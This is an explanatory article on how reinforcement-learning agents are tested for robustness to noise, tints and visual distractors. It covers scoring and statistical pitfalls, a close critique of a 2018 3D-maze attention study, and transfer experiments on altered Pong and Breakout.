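# How reinforcement-learning agents are tested for robustness to visual distractors and colour changes

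## What changes, what stays the same and how the results are scored

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents get all their information from images, such as a game screen or the feed from a camera beside a robot. They can learn to rely on details of the image that have nothing to do with the task. An agent that steers well through a maze with grey walls may get lost in the same maze with blue ones. Researchers test for this weakness by training an agent under one set of visual conditions and measuring its performance under another. They add noise to the image, tint it, swap the background, move the lights or put extra objects in view, but keep the task the same.

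### Learning from pixels

At every step the agent receives an image, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number and very often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns images into actions, and nowadays it is a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training means playing many episodes and adjusting the network to increase the return.

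In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from the video, the changes in score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions. The network had no access to the internal memory of the emulator (the program that imitates the console), which holds the true positions of ball and paddle. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Its design and settings were the same for every game, but the network had to be trained separately for each one. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well.

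A visual test measures an agent's preprocessing as well as its network. In their early set-up, Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale before the network received it, so a change of hue that left the brightness alone would not have affected their agent. They also fed in the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

Reward is the only feedback in training, and it does not show which pixels mattered. If a certain cloud always appears just before the finish line, the network may learn to use it as a cue. The cloud is then a spurious feature, something visible that goes with reward during training but does not matter to the task. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the term "observational overfitting" for cases where an agent fits to such features of the image while the underlying task stays the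 same.

### The hidden state and the renderer

A hidden state, *s*, underlies every image. In Pong, it consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and the two paddles. A renderer, *O*, turns the state into an image, *o*, and the policy, π, turns the image into an action, *a*. The rules of the game, *P*, then produce the next state from *s* and *a*, and a reward function, *r*, produces the reward.

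*s* → renderer *O* → *o* → policy π → *a* → rules *P* and reward *r* → next *s*

An appearance shift replaces the renderer and leaves *P* and *r* unchanged. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) build *KAGE-Bench* on this separation. They give the renderer a setting, ξ, that covers properties such as background and lighting and appears nowhere else in the system. Any drop in performance must then come from how the policy responds to the new images. They prove this as a theorem about the policy that the renderer and network together induce on the hidden state.

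Suppose instead that a tester leaves the picture alone and halves gravity, so that a simulated walking robot needs different movements. If the robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, a single observation does not show which gravity applies, and no policy that acts on the current observation alone can be the best one in both worlds. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) rules out such tests by proposing that one policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. New textures meet this condition because the best action in each state stays the same. Hidden changes to physics violate it, and a low score then no longer shows that the agent learned the wrong thing, because the agent may have had no way to achieve the best possible score.

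Irpan and Song add an informal rule that the policy should get all the information it needs to choose the optimal action. This also limits visual tests. For example, noise thick enough to hide the ball in Pong breaks the rule, even though the game's physics stays the same, because any player needs to see the ball. An extra object is a pure distractor only if the agent can pass through it, because an object that blocks the way also changes the physics.

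Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 55 test environments by whether the starting state, physics, appearance or reward varies. Appearance varies in 29 of them, but it is the only thing that varies in just ten. In the other 19, testers can't attribute a failure to appearance unless they can hold the other factors constant.

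### May the agent learn from the new picture?

In a zero-shot test, the tester trains the agent in the original environment, stops training, and measures the finished policy in the altered one. This tests whether the policy already ignores irrelevant changes. Kirk and colleagues allow an agent with a memory to adjust within an episode, but it may not carry what it learns into the next one. They give practical reasons for this restriction. Current agents are often too unsafe or too slow to learn while in use, and if a policy needs an expensive audit before use, every later update requires another audit.

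Fine-tuning means further training in the altered environment. It measures how quickly and completely an agent recovers its performance with extra practice, which is a more forgiving test than zero-shot evaluation. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as the naive way of carrying knowledge from one task to another. A fair test compares the fine-tuned agent with one trained from scratch in the altered environment. If the fine-tuned agent learns no faster, its earlier training did not help. An agent can also score well after fine-tuning even if it failed completely when first placed in the altered environment, so this score cannot replace a zero-shot result.

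Continual learning trains the agent on a sequence of conditions and tests whether it can learn each new one without losing the old ones. Pan and colleagues describe the usual measures. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the success rate in condition *j* after the agent has trained through conditions 1 to *i*, and *N* is the last condition, then forgetting for condition *i* is *p*(*i*, *i*) − *p*(*N*, *i*), or zero if that difference is negative. Suppose an agent reaches 90% success in daylight, then trains in dim light and reaches 85% there, but reaches only 40% when tested in daylight again. Its forgetting for daylight is 50 points, and its final average over both conditions is 62.5%. A fine-tuning study that tested only in dim light would have missed this loss. Another measure, forward transfer, compares the agent's learning curve in each new condition with that of an agent trained on that condition alone.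 It is positive when earlier conditions speed up learning.

### The generalization gap

The most common summary of a zero-shot test is the generalization gap, which comes in two forms:

absolute gap = training score − altered score

relative gap = (training score − altered score) ÷ training score

Cherepanov and colleagues use the relative form for success rates and the absolute form for returns. Average returns in their game are negative because the penalties outweigh the rewards, and a percentage of a negative number would be hard to read.

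Either form can mislead, as four invented agents show.

| Agent | Success in training environment | Success in altered environment | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% |
| B | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 10% |
| C | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 25% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0% |

Agent A has the largest gap in the table but is still the best choice for the altered environment, while Agent D has no gap but is useless. Agent C looks almost as fragile as A on the relative measure, though its gap amounts to one episode in a hundred.

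Cherepanov and colleagues found small return gaps in some of their tests simply because the agent failed in both versions. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and they recommend reporting the altered score first, with the gap as a supplement. They still consider the gap useful because benchmark tasks rarely resemble the eventual application. Someone who plans to use a training method elsewhere may prefer a smaller gap to a higher score, as better assurance that performance will carry over.

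### Averaging over episodes, training runs and games

A single episode is a noisy measurement because starting positions vary and many policies choose actions partly at random. Testers therefore run the same trained agent repeatedly and average the results. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard error over *n* episodes is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*). A 2018 maze test with noisy and tinted frames used 25 episodes for each average. At that number, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the measured rate can easily be anywhere from 64% to 96%. With the 128 episodes that Cherepanov and colleagues use, the range narrows to about 73–87%.

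Extra episodes measure one agent's performance more precisely, but they give no information about the next agent trained in the same way, which may behave quite differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes these differences to the network's random initial weights, chance in the environment, the order in which the algorithm revisits past experience, and even small irregularities in the graphics processor. Researchers call one complete training from a given random start a training run, or a seed. According to the textbook, reporting only one seed is "an anecdote" and does not count as evaluation.

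The number of runs needed depends on the task. In the tests for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more runs after that narrowed it only a little. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with twenty runs, because occasionally an agent failed to learn anything useful. A small sample can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three happened to have similar scores.

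Finally, most benchmarks average over several games or tasks. For instance, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran 30 episodes for each of three trained agents per algorithm on 17 Atari games. More episodes would not reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs, because each algorithm would still have only three runs per game. The average over games does not show on which games agents did badly, and it holds for other games only if the chosen ones are typical.

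### Putting different games on one scale

A good score is 20 in one Atari game and 20,000 in another, so raw scores cannot go into one average. The usual remedy is to rescale them:

normalised score = (agent's score − random agent's score) ÷ (reference score − random agent's score)

An agent that acts at random gets 0 and the reference player gets 1, or 100%. Scores therefore depend heavily on who the reference player is. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) evaluated Rainbow, then the leading general agent for Atari games. Its median score was about 200% on the usual human scale, apparently twice human level. When measured against world records, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

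A low human reference score can also make agents' normalised scores on one game so large that they dominate the average. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) left out Video Pinball for this reason in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Even without it, their best agent had a mean normalised score of 1,073% and a median of 248% over 54 games. A random player may also score more in a simplified version of a game, so Blüml and colleagues measured random play separately in the original and altered versions.

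To see what the common summaries do, take eight invented scores, from four training runs on each of two games.

| Game | Random agent | Human | Raw scores | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 1,200 | 300, 500, 700, 900 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 10, 18, 28, 110 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.9, 5.0 |

In order, the eight scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 5.0. Their mean is 0.99, which is about human level, although seven of the eight scores are below it. The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 0.45. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest: (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.475. If the highest score had been 50 instead of 5, the mean would have risen to 6.6, but the IQM would not have changed.

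Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It resists outliers better than the mean, and it averages the middle half of the scores, whereas the median depends on only one or two. But dropping the lowest scores can hide failures, which robustness tests are often meant to find. An agent that scores 0.8 under six visual changes and 0 under two has an IQM of 0.8. Its plain mean is 0.6 because it includes the two failures.

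A single number also needs an error margin, which the bootstrap provides without assuming any particular distribution. Evaluators draw four scores at random from the first game's four, putting each back before the next draw, and do the same for the second game. One draw might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 for the first game and 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 5.0 for the second, with an IQM of 0.5. Another might give 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.0, 0.0, 0.4, 0.9, with an IQM of 0.275. They repeat this thousands of times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the IQMs, and the range of the rest is a 95% interval. This version of the bootstrap is called stratified because the scores are resampled separately for each game.

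For these eight scores, the interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.68. The true level could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of human performance to well above human performance, and no formula can make up for having only four runs per game. The upper end is so high because the 5.0 appears three or four times in about one draw in twenty, and trimming doesn't remove every copy.

### Conclusions drawn from a handful of runs

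Agarwal and colleagues asked how often published comparisons would give the same result with new training runs. Their main case was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which agents learn from only two to three hours of play. Most papers had reported three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs, treating each sample as the results of a separate paper.

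The medians varied widely from sample to sample, and some published figures were well above or below the estimates from 100 runs. In one pair of algorithms, the one that is probably worse had the better published median. Small samples also shift the median systematically. For one algorithm, increasing the number of runs from five to 100 changed the median by 0.03, about 36% of that algorithm's average lead over a rival. Establishing a true improvement of 25% took about 25 runs with medians, and an improvement of 10% took 100 runs, far more than with the IQM.

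Differences in scoring distorted comparisons as much as chance did. Some papers reported the best score an agent reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm by the first, more generous method, it scored far higher than a newer one that had reportedly beaten it.

They then re-examined benchmarks more directly relevant to visual robustness. On six simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels that tests generalization, many claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of holding on a randomly chosen game. For one pair of algorithms, the chance was 40–50%.

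These findings matter most for claims about small differences. A claim that one training method is a few points more robust to appearance shifts than another is the kind that Agarwal and colleagues found unreliable. If all five runs of an agent fall from around 90% success to 10% when the background changes, the drop is clear without a confidence interval.

Their remedy also doesn't show how much individual agents differ. A bootstrap interval measures how precisely a study has estimated the average, and it shrinks as runs accumulate even if the agents vary widely. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. When they used the common algorithm PPO on one of these tasks, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed. Those failures lay outside the interval around the IQM and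 even outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, which matters most to anyone who will train one agent and rely on it.

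## Noise and tinted frames in a 3D maze

In *Attend Before you Act*, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) tested whether focusing on the more eye-catching parts of an image would make a reinforcement-learning agent more robust. They trained one agent on ordinary images of a 3D maze and another on images in which the less eye-catching parts were dimmer. After training, they added noise or coloured tints to the frames and compared the agents' scores.

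### The maze and the agent

The maze is a level of DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D platform built on the engine of the video game *Quake III Arena*. In *DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) describe the level as a test of navigating to a goal in a fixed layout. According to *Mix&Match* (2018), the walls, visual theme and object positions are the same in every episode, and only the agent's starting point varies. Because the colours never change, training does not discourage an agent from using them to recognise where it is.

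An apple is worth 1 point and the goal is worth 10. An agent that reaches the goal reappears at a new starting point and has to find the goal again, so a good agent reaches it as many times as it can before time runs out (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*). In *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022) later trained agents in the same maze and chose 60-second episodes to match the 2018 study. An agent that scores 97 points on average reaches the goal fewer than ten times per episode on average, and one that scores 39 reaches it fewer than four times.

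Both agents were versions of UNREAL ("unsupervised reinforcement and auxiliary learning"), which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. At each step, UNREAL receives an 84 × 84 pixel colour image. Two convolutional layers pick out local patterns and pass them to a layer of 256 units. An LSTM, a network component with memory, then combines the result with the agent's previous action and reward.

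Rewards are rare in a maze, so UNREAL also trains on three auxiliary tasks that need no extra labels. In pixel control, it learns which actions would most change different parts of the image. In reward prediction, it learns to predict from recent frames whether a reward is about to come. In value-function replay, it replays stored experience to improve its estimates of future reward. All three tasks share the convolutional layers and the LSTM with the part of the network that chooses actions, so what the network learns from them can also be used to choose actions. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agent learned much faster with these tasks.

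### Dimming what does not stand out

The second agent, called the visually attentive UNREAL agent, uses a saliency map, which gives every pixel a number *S* from 0 to 1 for how much it stands out. Khetarpal and Precup first considered a neural network trained to predict where people look, but it was too slow to run on every frame, so they used a faster calculation called the spectral residual method. It measures how strongly the image contains coarse and fine patterns, subtracts the average, and converts what is left back into positions in the image, which shows where the image breaks the general pattern. The final experiment used no human gaze data, and the calculation does not take the agent's task into account.

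Khetarpal and Precup print the formula for combining the map with the image, *I*, as a sum:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*x*, *y*) + (*S*(*x*, *y*) + α(1 − *S*(*x*, *y*)))

This does not fit their description. They write that setting α to 0 removes everything except the salient regions, but adding a number to a pixel cannot remove it. A product would:

new *I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*x*, *y*) × (*S*(*x*, *y*) + α(1 − *S*(*x*, *y*)))

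With the product, a pixel with *S* = 1 keeps its full brightness, and a pixel with *S* = 0 keeps a fraction α of its brightness. At α = 1, the image is unchanged. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also describe the method as a filter that attenuates the less salient parts.

Khetarpal and Precup chose α by trying several values in preliminary training runs. With α at 0, the agent learned little or nothing because it lost too much of the context. Values between 0.62 and 0.70 seemed to help, and 0.69 gave the fastest learning. The dimming at 0.69 is mild, with a pixel of brightness 200 falling to 138 if it does not stand out at all and to 169 if *S* is 0.5.

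The attentive agent's advantage in preliminary runs disappeared when Khetarpal and Precup trained both kinds of agent for 10 million steps and averaged over seven runs. It then learned slightly more slowly than plain UNREAL. Learning curves in this maze vary a lot from run to run, so the best of the few preliminary curves may have been due to luck. Khetarpal and Precup had also predicted that stronger dimming would make the agent more robust but lower its final score. They could not check this on the altered frames because they used only one dimming value there, 0.69.

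### Three tiers of altered frames

Khetarpal and Precup altered the frames in three ways, which they ranked by difficulty:

- Easy: they added Gaussian noise, which shifts pixel values by random amounts drawn from a bell curve.
- Moderate: they tinted frames at random, by the flip of a coin, always with the same hue of 0.25.
- Difficult: they tinted some frames at random, with different hues ranging from 0 to 1.

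The hue numbers come from HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (position on the colour circle), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (how bright it is). Hue runs from red at 0 through green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3 back to red at 1. For an orange-brown pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, changing only the hue to 0.25 gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which is yellowish green. Changing it to 0.6 gives 0.2, 0.44 and 0.8, which is blue. Khetarpal and Precup also scaled the RGB values, so their exact colours may have differed.

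Because chance decides which frames get a tint, the sequence flickers. If each frame has an even chance of being tinted, about half the frames in the moderate tier are yellow-green, and the picture switches between tinted and normal every two frames on average. In the difficult tier, each tinted frame can have a new colour. Both tiers differ from the example Khetarpal and Precup use to motivate their study, walking through a building with repainted walls, because a repainted wall keeps its new colour. An agent with a memory may get through the flickering maze by relying on the normal frames.

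### The scores

Khetarpal and Precup report the average score over 25 episodes, with the standard deviation across those episodes in brackets. Dividing this standard deviation by √25 = 5 gives the standard error of the average.

| Frames | UNREAL | Standard error | Change | Attentive UNREAL | Standard error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.92 (8.08) | 1.62 | – | 95.92 (10.88) | 2.18 | – |
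| Easy | 101.96 (9.656) | 1.93 | +5.2% | 96.96 (9.39) | 1.88 | +1.1% |
| Moderate | 92.64 (12.35) | 2.47 | −4.4% | 83.52 (10.09) | 2.02 | −12.9% |
| Difficult | 39.16 (11.44) | 2.29 | −59.6% | 40.52 (14.67) | 2.93 | −57.8% |

In the difficult tier, both agents that Khetarpal and Precup tested lost more than 55 points. That drop is at least fifteen times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. The noise did no measurable harm. UNREAL scored 5 points higher with it, but that gain is only about two standard errors and is more likely due to chance than to any benefit from the noise.

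Comparing the two agents requires combining the standard errors of their averages, which gives √(2.29² + 2.93²) ≈ 3.7 in the difficult tier.

| Frames | UNREAL's lead | Standard error of the lead | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 2.7 | −4.3 to 6.3 |
| Easy | 5.00 | 2.7 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| Moderate | 9.12 | 3.2 | 2.9 to 15.4 |
| Difficult | −1.36 | 3.7 | −8.7 to 5.9 |

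Plain UNREAL scored higher than the attentive agent in both the easy and moderate tiers, and its lead in the moderate tier was nearly three standard errors. Khetarpal and Precup nevertheless write, and repeat on their workshop poster, that the attentive agent is "relatively more robust to distractors" in these tiers. The results don't support this even if "more robust" means losing less of the original score, because in the moderate tier the attentive agent lost 12.9% and UNREAL only 4.4%. The attentive agent was ahead only in the difficult tier, by 1.36 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

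### One maze and an unknown number of agents

Even UNREAL's lead in the moderate tier is less certain than the interval suggests. The 25 "games" in the table are episodes in the same maze, and the standard deviations measure only the variation between those episodes. Khetarpal and Precup used seven training runs for the learning curves, but they do not say how many of the resulting agents they tested on altered frames. If they tested one agent of each kind, the 9-point lead could be due to a single lucky training run.

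Khetarpal and Precup put the three tiers under the heading "continual learning", but they tested the agents on them zero-shot, with no further learning. The tests therefore did not measure whether the agents would recover with practice or forget what they had learned.

The tiers differ in kind as well as in strength, although their names suggest a single scale of difficulty. The easy tier adds noise, the second tints the frames with one hue, and the third uses many hues, including some far from the maze's normal colours. The agents may have failed because the colours were unfamiliar or because they kept changing. A test with one unfamiliar hue throughout an episode would have helped to separate these explanations, and *KAGE-Bench* later varied such properties one at a time. Khetarpal and Precup don't give the strength of the noise, so the easy tier shows only that some small amount was harmless.

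Khetarpal and Precup examined the attentive agent's saliency maps to find out why it gained so little. The maps highlighted the score display much more than the objects in the maze. The display is visually prominent but does not help the agent find the goal. The weighting kept it bright while dimming parts of the maze by up to 31%. Because the score rises with every reward, it is also a spurious feature that an agent could easily learn, as it later proved to be in the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Khetarpal and Precup suggested that the method tends to pick out one dominant object at the expense of other salient regions. They also noted that it ignores motion and recommended trying better saliency models.

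### Better maps of what matters

In *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) called their earlier use of an off-the-shelf saliency method "naive" and instead trained a network to produce the saliency maps. The network reconstructs one frame of a game from another, with a penalty for every region it takes from the new frame, so it learns to mark only the few regions the reconstruction needs. On the Atari games shown in the paper, agents with these maps learned faster and scored higher, averaged over five training runs. Wu and colleagues did not test the agents on noisy or tinted frames, so the results provide little evidence about robustness.

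Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, did test robustness, mainly with videos playing behind simulated robots, and matched or beat earlier methods. They also multiply each frame by a mask, but a small network learns the mask from reward alone and can black out a pixel completely. They explain that a background identical in every training image does not hurt performance, so reward does little to teach the network to mask it. They therefore alter the training images strongly and at random, so that irrelevant pixels interfere with the task and masking them helps. By the same reasoning, a learned mask would have had little to learn from in the 2018 maze, which had one fixed colour scheme.

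Another way to improve the map is to tie it to the agent's movements. The agent in *TaskSense* (2026) also learns to infer which action led from one frame to the next. When it controlled a simulated running cheetah, its attention focused on the legs, but was more diffuse without this extra task.

In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 20 people operating a robot through its cameras. They then trained robot policies to imitate the people's actions and attend to the places they had looked at. On six tasks, the average success rate was 59.5% without gaze, 67.2% with an off-the-shelf estimate of gaze and 73.5% with the recorded gaze. Forcing the policy to follow human gaze too closely cut success to 38.0%, much as dimming everything but the salient regions had ruined learning in the maze.

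Across all 18 tasks, recorded gaze raised success from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar scenes and from 40.3% to 50.3% in altered ones. The absolute gap between familiar and altered scenes grew slightly, from 15.5 to 16.5 points, while the relative gap shrank from 28% to 25%. The robot became better at its tasks but showed little sign of becoming less sensitive to change. Some altered scenes also had objects in new places, so they did not test appearance alone.

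Khetarpal and Precup left open how an agent could learn to control where it looks. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes a robot that directs its own gaze. On a table strewn with colourful objects, the robot made a correct first grasp significantly more often than a policy that relied on a wrist camera. The wrist-camera policy often reached for the largest or most distinctive object. Most of the robot's missed grasps happened when it was looking in the wrong place.

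### Why a mask does not remove a tint

A good mask can hide an extra object on a table because the object takes up its own part of the image, but a tint also covers the goal and the walls that the agent steers by. The weighting in the maze experiment multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same number, which darkens the pixel but doesn't change its hue or saturation. Even a perfect saliency map would therefore have left a yellow-green tint on the walls.

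Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a robot experiment in *ActGaze* that fits this argument. They blurred parts of the camera image, measured how much worse the robot's predicted actions became, and trained the policy to attend to the parts where blurring did the most harm. They then had the robot join LEGO bricks, with 20 attempts per condition. With other bricks scattered around the target, the policy succeeded 15 times, compared with 13 for the same policy without guided attention. Under a strong lamp, which changed the look of the whole scene, each policy succeeded 11 times. A difference of two in 20 attempts may be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that guided attention failed to help with lighting than that it helped with clutter.

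An agent has to ignore colour even in the places it attends to if it is to cope with a tint. The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) partly does this. It divides the image into patches, ranks them by importance, and passes on only the positions of the top few. Colour can affect which patches the agent selects, but is not itself passed on. Tang, Nguyen and Ha cautioned that their agent was "nowhere close" to human generalization and that their test changes suited attention-based methods.

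Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trained this kind of agent in the 2018 maze and tested it in other DeepMind Lab mazes with different colours and textures. It could still navigate, and versions that also received depth information were less distracted by wall patterns and the score panel. But the new mazes also differed in layout and size, and the researchers did not compare the agent with one that lacked attention.

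Stronger evidence comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six kinds of input, including greyscale frames, object masks that hide the background but keep each object's appearance, and binary masks that replace every object with a white box. They then changed the colours without further training. Comparing the scores before and after the change, from three training runs per method, separates the effect of hiding the background from the effect of discarding the objects' appearance.

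| Game and change | Greyscale frames | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, new colours for both boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Riverraid, second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |

Hiding the background prevented much of the drop in scores, and almost all of it in Riverraid. In Boxing and Breakout, where the objects changed colour, only the binary masks kept scores near their original level. These results depended on software written for Atari games that located the objects for the agent, but an agent in a tinted maze would have to find objects itself.

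The masks also hid the river banks in Riverraid. Agents did well without seeing the banks while the river followed its usual course. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues also tested agents on a straightened river, which changes the layout as well as the picture. There, agents with binary masks scored 2,705, compared with 6,689 for agents trained on full frames.

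## Agents that keep learning after the change: altered Pong and a maze with changing light

Khetarpal and Precup did not train their maze agents on tinted frames, but other researchers kept training their agents after changing the picture. Several used the Atari games Pong and Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, because the frames are easy to alter without changing the game itself.

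### Altered Pong

In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on ordinary Pong for 10 million frames. A DQN estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21. Without further training, the agent averaged −15.9 over ten episodes with added Gaussian noise, and −20.9 with inverted colours.

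They then trained agents on four altered versions of Pong. One had noise, one had a fixed grid of lines over the picture, one had inverted colours, and one showed the picture at 75% of its size inside a black border. For each version they compared four ways of learning:

- starting from random weights
- fine-tuning the agent trained on ordinary Pong
- adversarial transfer, which trains the network to process altered frames as if they were ordinary ones
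- adversarial transfer from an agent that had seen inverted colours in 30% of its original training frames.

Adversarial transfer splits the agent into an encoder, which turns a frame into a list of features, and a predictor, which turns the features into estimates for each action. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify whether features came from an ordinary or an altered frame. A new encoder for altered frames is trained to make the discriminator classify its features as ordinary. It minimises −log *D*, where *D* is the discriminator's estimated probability that the features came from an ordinary frame. This loss falls from 2.3 at *D* = 0.1 to 0.1 at *D* = 0.9. Once the two encoders produce similar features, the old predictor can work with the new encoder.

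Hsu and colleagues compared the methods by their transfer score, a measure from Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*. It uses the area under the learning curve, which amounts to the average score over the whole of training:

transfer score = average score of the pre-trained agent during training ÷ average score of an agent trained from scratch

Here is an invented example with five measurements.

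| Agent | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Pre-trained | 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

The transfer score is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A score above 1 means that earlier training helped, and a score below 1 means that it hurt performance. The score depends on how long training lasts. With five more measurements, all at 40, the averages would be 35 and 30, and the transfer score would be only about 1.2. The ratio also makes sense only for positive scores, so Pong scores, which can be negative, must be shifted before they are divided.

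Fine-tuning reached 2 on noisy Pong, the top of the scale that Hsu and colleagues plotted, but on inverted Pong it did worse than training from scratch. Adversarial transfer reached stable performance at least 1 million frames sooner on the grid, scaled and inverted versions, averaged over three training runs. The best result on inverted Pong is weak evidence of adaptation to a new look, because that agent had already trained on inverted frames.

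Rusu and colleagues had earlier trained agents on seven variants of Pong, which they called "Pong Soup": added noise, a black background, a white background, a zoomed picture, and pictures flipped vertically, horizontally or both ways. They were mainly studying the progressive network, which freezes the trained network and adds a new one beside it that can use the old one's features. The old network cannot forget because its weights never change, but each new condition makes the system larger, and the agent has to be told which network to use.

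| Method | Mean transfer score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining only the output layer | 35% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 181% | 160% |
| Progressive network, frozen part random | 134% | 131% |
| Progressive network, frozen part trained on another variant | 209% | 169% |

The 134% is a control result from a frozen network with random weights. That network contains no knowledge of Pong, so the gain must come from something else, such as the larger network. Compared with this control, the benefit of earlier training is much smaller than it appears from the 209% alone. All these figures are also biased upwards, because Rusu and colleagues ran each method 25 times with different settings and averaged the best three.

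They also examined which layers the new network had to relearn, by estimating how much its actions depended on each layer's features. After a move from ordinary to horizontally flipped Pong, the agent reused its early visual layers but had to relearn the later layer that processed the positions of the ball and paddle. After a move to noisy Pong, it relearned some of the earliest filters. After a move from noisy to ordinary Pong, all the visual layers transferred. Filters that work on noisy images also work on clean ones, which is one reason to include altered images in the original training.

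### Breakout, where starting again was no slower

Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) got a less encouraging result from fine-tuning in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*. They made four versions of Breakout by adding a brick-sized rectangle, a square that jumped between three positions every 1,000 steps, green lines, or diagonals on the left of the background. An agent that scored over 400 in the original game never scored more than 3 in any of them.

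They then trained for 60 million frames on each version, three times per method. They tried fine-tuning the whole network, fine-tuning it after resetting the output layers, freezing the first three layers, and freezing those while resetting the rest. At best, these methods took as long as training from scratch. With the added rectangle, agents that started from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the pre-trained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

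Gamrian and Goldberg describe this as consistent with the earlier Pong results. That is true of the agents that retrained only their output layer, but fine-tuning the whole network sped up learning in Pong Soup. Both studies used the same learning algorithm, A3C. The earlier study picked its best three of 25 runs, which would favour fine-tuning if it works well only with the right settings, while Gamrian and Goldberg had only three runs to average. Another possible reason is that an agent with a well-trained policy tries few alternatives, so it may take a long time to learn that its old behaviour no longer works.

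Gamrian and Goldberg's second experiment showed that the agents could still play and that the problem lay in how the network processed the altered images. They left the policy unchanged and trained a separate network to translate altered frames into ordinary ones, using 100,000 frames from the altered game. Training the policy itself had taken 43 million frames. With translated frames, the policy scored between 300 and 362, compared with at most 3 without translation and 302 in the original game. The translation was fragile, however. They had to test many versions of the translator in the game to pick the best, and with a different translation method the policy scored only 26 on the rectangle version.

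### What learning speed adds to a zero-shot score

A zero-shot score near the bottom of the scale shows that a policy fails, but not whether its training is still useful. Hsu and colleagues' agent scored −15.9 with noise and −20.9 with inverted colours, both heavy defeats. With further training, the network adapted quickly to the noise, but its weights were a worse starting point than random ones for learning the inverted picture.

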